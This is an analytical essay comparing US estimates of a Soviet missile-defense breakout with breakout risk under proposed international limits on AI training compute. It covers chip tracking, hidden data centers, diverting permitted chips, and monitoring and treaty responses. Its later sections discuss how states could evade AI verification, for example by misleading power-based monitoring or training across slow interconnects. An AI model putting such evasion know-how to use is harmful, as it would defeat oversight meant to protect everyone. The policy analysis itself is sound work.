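The Soviets called the new Moscow system A-135. Design work began in 1971, and the government approved the project in 1978, when crews were also starting to build the Pushkino radar. In April 1985, US agencies expected the system to be complete by about 1987. Three months later, Soviet leaders approved a plan that required only that it be ready for tests in 1987, so the US agencies expected completion somewhat earlier than the Soviets planned.

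According to *Very modest expectations* (2012), an article on Soviet assessments of the system, engineers tested a prototype at Sary Shagan from March to October 1987 and found that it needed serious work. The Ministry of Defense refused to accept it and sent it back to industry. Crews finished building the Pushkino radar in October 1987, but the system did not enter trial service until December 1989, with engineers from industry helping to operate it. Podvig found that crews began installing the interceptors around Moscow only in 1990 and finished in 1992. The system went on combat duty in 1995, and www1.ru (2025), a Russian news site, dates its formal adoption to 17 February of that year.

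The size of the US error depends on which of these dates counts as completion. The April 1985 forecast was too early by more than two years for trial service, about five years for a full set of interceptors and about eight years for combat duty. The agencies' December 1988 forecast of 1989 was right for trial service, but none of the new interceptors was in place at that point.

Technical problems explain the delay up to 1987, but after that the project also lost much of its priority. Soviet planners had wanted A-135 to intercept up to 35 Pershing II missiles, which the United States had based in West Germany, but in 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate missiles of that range. Soviet estimates of the system's performance against other missiles were also becoming more pessimistic. *Very modest expectations* reports a Soviet assessment that it could stop only one or two intercontinental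 missiles. A Minuteman III carried three warheads and the newer MX ten, so this meant 3 to 20 warheads. In 1982 US agencies had judged that the system could defend critical targets against some tens of warheads.

Soviet designers may have had modest aims from the start. According to *Moscow missile defense undergoes upgrade*, a trade-press article from Air Recognition, they judged around 1970 that a defense against a massive strike was unrealistic, and recommended working on early-warning systems and on protecting Moscow from small attacks.

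A-135 took 17 years to go from approval to combat duty, but its priority fell after 1987, so that period does not show how fast the Soviet Union could have built a defense in a hurry. The failed tests are better evidence because they took place while A-135 still had high priority. The agencies' 1982 timetable assumed that the first launchers of a breakout would appear in about 1985, and the fast Gazelle interceptor was to serve both at Moscow and elsewhere. In 1987, the Soviet military still would not accept A-135, which used Gazelle. Soviet leaders could have overruled the military to save time, but they would have deployed a defense with known faults.

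### The Flat Twin's program

The Flat Twin and Pawn Shop radars were part of a system called S-225. According to Wikipedia's *5N65 radar*, work on the S-225 began in the early 1960s, and it competed with two other designs, including the one the Soviet Union chose for Moscow's first missile defense. Engineers installed a prototype at Sary Shagan in 1971. They checked a second one there in 1975, then took it apart and shipped it to the Pacific coast, where it measured the paths of test missiles landing in Kamchatka. The Soviet military never put the S-225 into service.

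The designers intended the S-225 to protect important sites against one or two warheads, and also considered it for the lower layer of the Moscow defense. The translated Military Review article *Anti-missile defense of Moscow. Part II* describes a 1971 design for A-135 with S-225 units near the capital and three groups of long-range interceptors more than 600 kilometers away. The ABM Treaty, signed the next year, allowed launchers only within 150 kilometers of Moscow, so the outer groups would have violated it. None of these accounts describes the S-225 as part of a nationwide defense.

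GlobalSecurity's *S-225 / ABM-2* puts the end of the program in the late 1970s, while Podvig puts it in the early 1980s and says that what remained went into A-135. He relies on a memo that Soviet officials wrote in about December 1986 to assess claims Robert Gates had made in public the month before. The difference may not mean much, because Soviet officials usually let a program run out of money and support rather than formally canceling it.

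On either date, the program was over or nearly over when the agencies treated it, in the 1982 estimate, as the basis for a widespread defense. US satellites could see the radars at the test range, but a ministry's loss of interest would have been much harder to detect. The hardware still existed, so a breakout based on it was not impossible, but Soviet leaders would have had to revive a design whose first prototype was already 11 years old.

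The later accounts do not mention mass production of the Flat Twin or a decision to deploy it across the country. This omission is weak evidence by itself, since a factory could have built some radars that these accounts don't record. But it is consistent with the Pentagon's 1988 finding of no mass production and with the two prototypes listed on Wikipedia, one fewer than US intelligence saw.

The Soviet Union was also working on a replacement. The S-550, a mobile or relocatable system for protecting "objects of special importance", was due to begin flight tests in 1990 and be ready for deployment in 1992. This schedule supports the agencies' 1986 judgment that a Soviet government planning a widespread defense would probably wait for new equipment in the early to middle 1990s. The DIA's director had seen no reason to expect such a wait, but he did not know that the older system was no longer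 part of Soviet plans.

### How long the large radars took

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) gives enough dates to calculate several Soviet lead times. In the table below, the start date for Krasnoyarsk comes from the US photographic analysts. The start date for Pushkino comes from the CIA's 1983 report, and its trial-service date comes from Podvig's later article. Balkhash is the site that US analysts called Sary Shagan, and Gabala is the one they called Lyaki.

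| Radar | Work began | Entered service | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olenegorsk and Skrunda (Hen House) | 1963–64 | August 1970 | 6–7 years |
| Balkhash and Mishelevka (Hen House) | 1967–68 | First units by 1972; combat duty October 1976 | 4–5 years; 8–9 years |
| Pechora | September 1975 | 1984 | 8–9 years |
| Gabala | Ordered April 1975 | 1985 | About 10 years from the order |
| Pushkino | By May 1978 | December 1989 (trial service) | About 11.5 years |
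| Krasnoyarsk | About 1981 | Never | – |
| Balkhash and Mishelevka (new type) | By 1983 | Unfinished in 2002 | – |
| Baranovichi | 1982 | Still in tests in early 2002 | About 20 years, with a long pause |
| Skrunda and Mukachevo (new type) | After 1983 | Never | – |

Some of these times are longer than construction took, because the military put several Hen House radars on combat duty together and the first ones working had to wait for the rest. Pechora is probably the best guide to how long a single large radar took to build in the 1970s and 1980s.

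The Pechora and Gabala radars both entered service five years behind schedule. Soviet planners had therefore expected each to take only about four or five years, roughly as long as the United States needed for its Safeguard radars. Podvig cites a Soviet commander who recalled serious problems with the data-processing equipment and software. Electronics and testing had also made up about half the work on the American radars.

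Podvig reports that the Soviet government approved the Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1979, as part of a plan for a series of new early-warning radars. That is probably why one press account said work began in about 1979, although the photographs pointed to 1981.

In the 1982 estimate, the agencies thought the Soviets could finish a new network of interior radars by the early 1990s, though the released parts do not give a lead time for a single large radar. If work had started at the beginning of 1983, a radar built at Pechora's pace would have been ready in 1991 or 1992, as the agencies expected, but one built at Pushkino's pace would not have been ready until mid-1994. Pushkino is the closer comparison because it covers every direction, as would the interior radars that the CIA and INR had in mind. The agencies' assumption was reasonable, but they probably overestimated somewhat how fast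 the Soviets could build.

Analysts expected the Krasnoyarsk radar to operate in 1987 or 1988, six or seven years after work began. If they had assumed it would take as long to build as Pechora, they would have forecast 1989 or 1990.

Building several radars at once was even harder. Podvig describes nine sites outside Moscow for the new generation of large radars, the same number that Gates listed in 1987. Only three had working equipment of this generation when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Work at Krasnoyarsk stopped for political reasons, and the breakup ended some of the other projects. But the new radars at Balkhash and Mishelevka were still unfinished at the end of 1989, after at least six years of construction. To build faster, the Soviet government could have given such work more money and people, but it would also have needed them for four or five interior radars, as well as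 the launch sites and factories.

Slower radars would have given the United States more warning, but only if a defense needed new ones. In the earlier example for Force A, a 10-year building time left a margin of 3 years. If the interior radars took 11.5 years, as Pushkino did, the margin would be:

*11.5 − 1 − 6 = 4.5 years*

The delays would also have weakened a defense that used only the border radars, because it would have had to rely on the older Hen House radars in several directions.

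These lead times depended on how the radars were built. Russia's later Voronezh early-warning radars arrive from the factory as large modules, which crews assemble on a prepared site. Russian officials have claimed that building one takes about a year and a half to two years. That figure probably leaves out the factory work, and it may leave out much of the testing before combat duty. Even so, satellite images would show far less construction if a country could put up radars this quickly. The pace of its deployment would probably depend on something else, such as the production of interceptors or engagement radars.

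### Whether the border radars could support a defense

Podvig's history gives some support to both sides of the agencies' dispute about the border radars. He thinks the first Hen House radars were probably built mainly to support missile defense, and that using them to launch missiles on warning of an attack came later. Until 1967 the Soviet Union was working on a national missile defense that used the technology of the first Moscow system. Podvig suggests that four Hen House radars begun in 1967 and 1968 may have been for defenses the government was then considering.

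Soviet planners had once thought of the border radars as part of a wider defense, much as the DIA and the Army later assumed. The first radars sent information to the Moscow missile-defense system, but Podvig reports serious problems in making the two compatible. Connecting the same radars to scores of new sites during a breakout would have been harder than connecting them to Moscow, a single fixed site where there were years to prepare.

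The purpose of the radars also changed. In 1972 Soviet designers proposed combining radars and satellites into one early-warning system, and the large radars of the next 15 years were part of that plan. The designers still intended the network to work with the Moscow defense. Podvig's sources do not address whether the radars would survive an attack or whether commanders would rely on them after nuclear explosions had begun, the questions that most divided the agencies.

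### What Soviet leaders had decided

The clearest evidence of Soviet intentions is a decision by the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers on 15 July 1985 to approve two large research programs, one mainly for ground-based defenses and one for space-based weapons. Their goal was to have the necessary technology by 1995 "in case the deployment of a multi-layered missile defense system would be necessary". The government did not commit to deploying anything. Podvig found this in a memo that described the "actual situation" behind US accusations of treaty violations. Officials writing for their own side had less reason to hide a deployment plan than they would have had in public.

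The decision describes an option for the 1990s. An American deployment under SDI was the obvious case in which a defense would become "necessary", but the quoted words do not rule out others. Most of the projects were older than SDI, and the defense industry used Reagan's program as a reason to ask for more money.

One of those older projects partly supports the suspicion that the Soviet Union wanted to defend more than Moscow. In 1978, five years before Reagan announced SDI, the Soviet government approved a second system, A-235, to protect "main administrative centers and military objects". Deploying it that way would have broken the treaty, which allowed each country only one defended area.

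A-235 was a long way from deployment. The 1985 plan called for a draft design by 1988. A-135 took 11 years from government approval to trial service, and at the same pace A-235 would have been ready in about 1999. The comparison is rough, but it agrees with the CIA's December 1988 estimate that a new system could not be ready before the late 1990s.

Soviet planning documents from 1987 also give little sign of a planned breakout. That January, officials considered how Soviet strategic forces should develop in four possible futures. Both countries kept the ABM Treaty in two of these, and the United States abandoned it in the other two. The Soviet Union did not leave first in any of the four. The January document was mainly about offensive missiles, so officials may have had no reason to discuss a secret plan for defenses in it, but a breakout would have greatly affected their planning for those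 missiles.

In a November 1987 memorandum published by George Washington University, six senior Soviet officials called the charge that their country was preparing a territorial defense biased and false. Because they were agreeing on what to tell the Americans, this is weaker evidence than their willingness to give up the right to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. A government that expected to want a nationwide defense soon would have had good reason to keep that right.

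By then Soviet policy was moving toward cheaper answers to SDI, such as better missiles and antisatellite weapons. Podvig reports a Soviet estimate that one package of antisatellite and space-surveillance projects would cost about 5 percent as much as the ground-based defense program. He found no evidence that work on beam weapons continued after 1987. The Pentagon's public claims about lasers were its least accurate. The Soviet Union had ended its main missile-defense laser program in 1978 because it did not work well enough, and a Soviet commission set up after Reagan's speech thought prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

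### How to judge the estimates

The Soviet Union did not break out, but the 1982 timetable could still have been right. The agencies had estimated what could happen if Soviet leaders decided to build a defense in 1982, and the leaders made no such decision. It is fairer to judge the agencies on whether they were right about the parts of the defense and how long each would take.

By that test their record is mixed. They were roughly right about how long a large radar took to build. They were too optimistic about the Moscow system, and they assumed nationwide deployments would use an engagement radar whose program was ending. Both errors made a Soviet defense look closer than it was. The head of INR, who had said that no significant defense would exist within the decade, was probably right about Soviet capability as well as about what happened. Still, nobody can know how much a determined government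 would have sped up the work.

The outcome is even weaker evidence about the odds the agencies gave. If the true chance of a breakout in the 1980s was 10 percent, the chance of seeing none was 90 percent, and if it was 30 percent, the chance of seeing none was still 70 percent. The absence of a breakout is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely at 10 percent as at 30 percent, which is hardly enough to choose between them. The documents from 1985 and 1987 are better reasons to prefer the lower figure.

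Katayev's papers do not settle whether Soviet leaders wanted to be able to break out of the ABM Treaty. He worked for the officials who supervised the defense industry, so his papers are mostly about research programs, schedules and negotiations. Podvig used them to study a different question, the Soviet response to SDI. To learn whether the leaders wanted a breakout capability, historians would need the General Staff's war plans and records of any discussion among the top leaders about leaving the treaty. They would also need factory records to find out how many Flat Twin radars the Soviet Union made.

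The Soviet Union may also have had no single intention. Podvig describes an industry that pushed for its own systems with little thought for their effect on stability, and political leaders who doubted that they could control it. He thinks there was a real prospect that the industry would deploy some of these systems. The Soviet Union could therefore have come closer to a nationwide defense without its leaders deciding to build one.

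## Warning time under proposed international limits on AI

Several researchers have proposed international limits on the most advanced AI systems. Some of them worry about breakout, much as US analysts did about Soviet missile defense. A government could follow the rules while it gathered the equipment for a prohibited AI system, then build the system before anyone could respond.

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that gradually adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. The largest runs use many thousands of specialized chips in data centers, buildings full of computers with their own power and cooling equipment. Researchers often count chips in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia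 chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The same chips can also run finished models for customers, which engineers call inference.

### What the proposals would limit

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than people until researchers know how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft also restricts research on training, because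 better methods can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations.

Detection would start with locating AI chips. Countries would have 120 days to find every group of chips on their territory equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it into declared facilities open to inspection. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, while intelligence agencies and whistleblowers looked for hidden ones. If a government or company broke the limits, members could impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage the work, seize the chips or attack the data center.

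Two other studies focus more on detection than on the response. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain, partly because secret data centers may be hard to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

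Newer work looks at how such an agreement might break down or end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the end of a cap on training compute agreed between the NATO countries and China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which each country can restart its own program if it catches the other cheating.

Gan compares his problem with nuclear arms control. He cites a 1989 US assessment of how to verify the START treaty, which distinguished between collecting information, judging its strategic significance and having countermeasures ready in time. Scher and colleagues define breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it, and they cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent for monitoring by satellite. Neither source compares AI chips with the radars covered by the ABM Treaty, so that comparison is an inference from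 the two cases.

### Building new capacity

The warning margin is the building time minus the time needed to detect the construction and respond to it. For AI, the building time must also include the training run, because a data center poses no threat until a model has been trained in it.

New data centers go up much faster than Soviet radars did. The table lists figures Finke cites from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, along with a judgment by Scher and colleagues about chips.

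| Step | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Building a gigawatt-scale data center | 12 months | Fastest planned schedule |
| Completing a data center for leading AI models | About 4 months | Fastest so far |
| Rebuilding AI infrastructure if existing chips and the chip supply chain were gone | Perhaps a decade or more | Judgment, not a measurement |

The radar at Pechora took eight to nine years to build. Even a data center project that took twice as long as the fastest one planned would give far less warning. The data center times are best cases, though, and do not show how long a country would wait for chips or electricity it had not arranged in advance.

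Getting chips would take the longest for a country starting with nothing. In 2025 the Taiwanese company TSMC made around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. A country could not quickly or secretly copy that supply chain. A country that already had the chips could skip this step.

Construction of a data center would also not be enough to prove a violation. The MIRI draft lets members install new chips in declared facilities, much as the ABM Treaty let each side build early-warning radars on its border. Only an undeclared center would clearly break the rules. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within days or weeks, because centers that large are hard to hide. They think agencies could probably find centers with about 10,000, are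 unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

### Diverting chips that already exist

Diversion means turning existing, permitted computing capacity to a prohibited use. Suppose a government takes 100,000 H100-equivalents that have been running approved models and uses them for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit in the MIRI draft. Suppose also that the chips achieve 35 percent of their theoretical speed, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. The run would take:

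*5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 14 million seconds, or about 165 days*

With a million chips it would take about 17 days. These times leave out experiments, failed runs and data preparation, which would slow a government down. But a government could save time by continuing to train a model it already had.

The next table compares the routes using two invented figures, a detection delay of 30 days and a response time of 90 days. Each new data center holds 100,000 chips.

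| Route | Building and training time | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| New center, built in 12 months | 530 days | 410 days |
| New center, built in 4 months | 285 days | 165 days |
| Existing 100,000 chips | 165 days | 45 days |
| Existing million chips | 17 days | −103 days |

Diverting existing chips removes most of the margin, and having enough of them makes it negative. The United States took two years or more to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, and a detection delay that long would be longer than any route in the table takes.

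This is much the same question that divided the US agencies over the Soviet border radars, namely whether the slowest part of the prohibited system to build already exists for a permitted purpose. The agencies could reasonably disagree about whether early-warning radars would work in a nationwide defense, but there is less doubt about the chips because AI companies already use them for both training and inference. Gan treats serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research as competing uses of the same chips.

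It makes more sense to question the connections between chips. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, but much less during inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections so that, for example, groups of 128 chips could communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the data center. Each group could still run a text model efficiently, but the groups could not easily train one together.

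The ABM Treaty's rule that early-warning radars face outward worked similarly, by letting each side keep the radars while making them less useful for a nationwide defense. A government that wanted to divert the chips would first have to change the connections, and inspectors might notice. Better methods of training across slow connections would weaken this safeguard. They would also let several smaller data centers act as one, so a government might not need a single huge site. Twenty centers with 5,000 chips each would have the 100,000 chips in the example.

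### Why the margin could shrink during an agreement

A country could lawfully shorten its breakout time by adding chips. In Gan's model of a pause, a leading country and a follower both stop advancing their AI but continue to acquire computing power, which doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it catches up in 12 months with the leader, which is still paused.

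The catch-up takes longer than the original six-month lead because much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader's ideas, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. But the extra computing power speeds up the follower's own research. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of pause and to 5.7 months after two years. A monitoring system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

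Gan's condition for a timely response is similar to the warning margin in that the paused leader has to restart before the follower catches up. The leader restarts when it has detected the cheating and finished preparing, or when the pause ends on schedule, whichever comes first. Gan also asks when both countries would voluntarily pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In his example, they would do so for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start.

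These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he says no evidence guides the values he gives to national survival and control. The dates are less reliable than the general result, which is that a country will gradually lose warning time if computing power grows, the limits stay the same, and its monitoring of its rival gets no faster.

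In the model, monitoring can also deter a breakout without reliably catching one. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, because a country that is caught ends up in a dangerous race. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries paid for the most monitoring they would accept in the example, cheating would succeed about 51 percent of the time. A government that wanted dependable warning would have to value it more than Gan assumes or find a much cheaper way to monitor.

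### Better algorithms and copied models

Unlike building a Soviet radar, training an AI to a given level of capability gets easier each year as researchers publish better methods. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. The next table applies that rate to the capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the first example.

| Years of progress | Compute needed | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
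|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.5 years | 165 days | 17 days |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 18 months | 55 days | 6 days |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 months | 18 days | 2 days |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 months | 6 days | 15 hours |

The 10,000-chip column matters most for hidden facilities, because Scher and colleagues expect that to be about the smallest size intelligence agencies could track with some confidence. Such a facility would at first need four and a half years, which leaves plenty of time for discovery, but after three years of progress it would need two months.

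The rate is uncertain. If the compute needed halved each year, then after three years the 10,000-chip run would still take about seven months. If it fell by a factor of five each year, the run would take about two weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Finke acknowledges that a cap on compute alone would not stop this progress. An effective ban on research would probably slow it, since the past rate comes from a period when thousands of people were free to work on the problem.

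Copying a finished model is easier still, because its weights are computer files. A government that stole them would skip the training run and the warning it would have given. Many companies have released their models' weights publicly. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit by mid-2025. They think it is too late to stop people from using the ones whose weights are public, so their draft limits further training of models made before the treaty to 10²³ FLOP. The 100,000 chips in the example could do that much training in about 48 minutes.

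Copying also makes a late response less effective. The Soviet Union could settle the Krasnoyarsk dispute by tearing down the radar, and the United States could have accepted the same remedy even after the radar was working. Destroying a data center after a training run would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, so other countries would have to act before the run finished or control every place where someone might use the model.

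### What would count as a dangerous capability

The agencies in the 1980s never fully agreed on how much missile defense was militarily significant, but they could describe the capability in terms of targets protected and warheads stopped. Nobody can describe an AI model's capabilities in comparable terms before training it. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they concede that no one knows how much compute would produce it. Their thresholds are cautious guesses, which they expect governments to revise.

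The time it takes to cross a legal threshold is therefore a poor measure of warning time. In the diversion example, 100,000 chips would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours. No response could be that fast, but it might not need to be, because a model just over the limit would probably be no more dangerous than those already in public use. Warning time depends more on how long the run would take to reach a capability worth breaking the treaty for, and estimates of that could differ by months or years.

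Baker and colleagues separate the question of whether a run complied with a limit from the question of whether the limit made anyone safer. Inspectors might prove that a run used fewer than a certain number of operations, but governments would still need other evidence to judge the limit's effect on safety.

The same uncertainty applies to what counts as winning a race. Gan counts a secret advance as decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. Yet in his calibration, a leader that restarts after a 36-month pause still reaches the model's most advanced capability first. The breakout succeeds only if the follower can use its temporary lead to gain something important, such as a lasting military or economic advantage. If it cannot, the leader has more time to respond than the catch-up figures suggest.

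### Detection delays and false alarms

Monitoring under the MIRI draft would be far more intrusive than anything the United States could do at Krasnoyarsk. Inspectors could be present at declared data centers, perhaps with cameras and power meters, and might notice a prohibited run within hours or days. If the government expelled them, that would also serve as a warning. Detection would take longer if the government hid chips or used declared ones deceptively.

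Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would probably find it difficult to tell what kind of work chips are doing from measurements such as power use if a government were trying to mislead them. Rerunning part of the work would give stronger evidence, but both countries would have to trust that the computers used to rerun it would not leak secrets. Baker and colleagues are optimistic that states could eventually build six useful layers of verification, but they warn that governments could probably evade the layers that depend on chips and sensors until engineers have made substantial progress on them.

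Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council then called for a special inspection, the government would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. If the accusing country waited for the explanation, six days could pass before the inspection began, even if the Council decided immediately. That is a small part of a 165-day run but more than a third of a 17-day one.

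The Council could take much longer, because its decisions require consensus and its first members would be the United States and China. Either country could block an inspection of itself. The other could still use its own intelligence services, and would probably treat the refusal as evidence of guilt. But a refusal would be much like the evidence the United States had at Krasnoyarsk, where officials knew something was wrong years before they agreed on what it meant.

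The draft avoids part of that problem by presuming that anyone who conducts unauthorized AI development beyond the limits is trying to create superintelligence, so members would not have to prove intent. The ABM Treaty's rules on where radars could be located had a similar advantage. But a presumption cannot establish what the chips were doing, and it could lead members to accuse someone who made an innocent mistake of trying to create superintelligence.

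False alarms could be common even with accurate monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors check 1,000 groups of chips in one country every month and wrongly report a violation in one check out of a thousand. They would raise 12 false alarms a year, or about 120 for each real violation if one happened every ten years. Inspecting after each false alarm would stay within the draft's limit of 20 special inspections per country each year, but officials who had seen many false alarms might be slow to believe a true one.

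Requiring two independent methods to agree would reduce false alarms. If each method was wrong once in a thousand checks and their errors were unrelated, there would be about one false alarm every 83 years. In practice the errors would overlap, because an unusual but legal project might confuse both methods. Waiting for the second method would also delay warnings, and requiring both to agree would cause monitors to miss some real violations.

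Gan leaves this problem out of his model by assuming that every report of a violation is true. That makes restarting after a report look safer than it would be. During the 1980s, a mistaken belief in a Soviet breakout might have wasted money and worsened the arms race. Under the MIRI draft, a similar mistake could lead to a military attack, which the Council would review only afterward.

### What a timely response would require

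The United States expected to respond to a Soviet missile defense with more warheads and decoys. The AI proposals include different responses, and the margin depends heavily on which one a government chooses.

A cyberattack or an air strike might stop the project within days of leaders deciding on it, so even a few weeks of warning could be enough. But neither the United States nor China could attack the other's data centers without risking a war between nuclear powers. A threat to attack is more believable against a weaker country. Scher and colleagues include military action because they think a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and they hope stating the threat openly will deter violations. Sanctions are much less dangerous, but the training run could easily finish before they had any effect.

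Restarting a rival program is the response in Gan's model. Suppose two countries have 100,000 chips each, and one secretly begins the 165-day run. The other notices after 30 days, needs 15 days to clear its own chips of other work, and starts an identical run. Its response time is 180 days, so the margin is:

*165 − 30 − 180 = −45 days*

A country that restarted its own run in response to a violation would finish 45 days after the violator. With twice as many chips, it would finish its run in about 83 days, more than a month before the violator. Each country would therefore have a reason to keep more chips than the other as insurance, which would shorten the breakout time for both. Restarting would also bring back the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

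Withdrawal rules create another difficulty. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its monitored chips. Finke proposes four months, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to reach the limit and is starting to build a data center. He bases this on the fastest such project, which took about four months.

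A long notice period gives other members more warning when a country withdraws lawfully, but it also delays any member that wants to respond lawfully to another country's breakout. If a country had to wait 12 months before exceeding the limit, a rival with 100,000 existing chips could finish the run in the example twice in that time. The long period makes sense in the MIRI draft because its main response is to stop the violator, which members could do without withdrawing first. It would work badly in an agreement that relied on members restarting their own training.

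### Caps on chips and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to limit the number of chips. Suppose a country needs 120 days of warning, as in the invented example with 30 days for detection and 90 for a response. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take a rival at least that long if the rival had no more than about 138,000 H100-equivalents, which is only somewhat more than one of the largest data centers had in 2025. If algorithms improved at the cited rate, the cap would have to fall to about 46,000 after one year and 15,000 after two.

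Under the MIRI draft's milder approach, the Executive Council could limit the number of new chips made each year to prevent a rapid breakout. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks because computing power keeps growing, so a limit that held total computing power constant should prevent most of that loss. The limit would not affect the chips that countries already had.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips or closing the factories. They accept that this would lengthen the breakout time, but doubt that it is worth losing the chips' other uses, from medical research to running existing AI services. They think monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Their plan therefore depends on governments deciding quickly, whereas a smaller stock of chips would give them more time. Destroying the declared chips would also make any hidden ones more valuable,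 so governments would still need a way to find them.

Monitoring how people use chips would preserve more of the chips' benefits, but the best methods do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of two to five years to develop secure monitoring features inside chips, and Scher and Thiergart say that most of the approaches they reviewed need years of research. On-site inspectors could fill some of the gap, but companies and armed forces would worry about exposing their secrets. Monitoring also cannot stop a government that decides to break the treaty openly.

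Some proposals would let other countries interrupt a breakout without attacking. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and chips that would stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licenses. Governments could also put important data centers in third countries. These measures would greatly shorten the response time, but a rival might misuse them in an unrelated crisis, and a design flaw could give hackers the same power. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action. That would reduce the risk of misuse, but a violator that was one of those parties could refuse to approve action against itself.

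Another option is to lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. Anthony Aguirre's proposal *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would give this power to an international agency that received regular reports on AI chip use. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body lower the limit immediately for up to 30 days, but the Council would have to agree to keep it lower after that.

Lower limits would require governments to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If the 16-chip threshold in the MIRI draft fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop below one H100 in the third year. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued at this rate, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

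This is Scher and colleagues' main reason for restricting research, although they acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview and track many of them. A large secret project would probably attract attention. But a few people working with common equipment could escape notice, and rules strict enough to catch them might interfere with a lot of harmless science. A government with lists of researchers and control over computing might also use both against its opponents. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because they think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

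### The United States and China

None of the proposals had government backing when they were written. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI. The closest agreement they cite between the two countries, from 2024, restricts AI control over nuclear weapons but does not limit training, chips or data centers.

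They suggest starting with smaller steps. The two governments would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and data center locations, and give notice of major training runs. Both governments would test verification methods before agreeing to binding limits. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as an example, the US and China reach an agreement in 2029, and development pauses from 2035 to 2040.

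A gradual approach would give engineers time to develop better monitoring. It would also let both countries accumulate chips. Either country could then start a breakout with the chips it had legally acquired before an agreement began.
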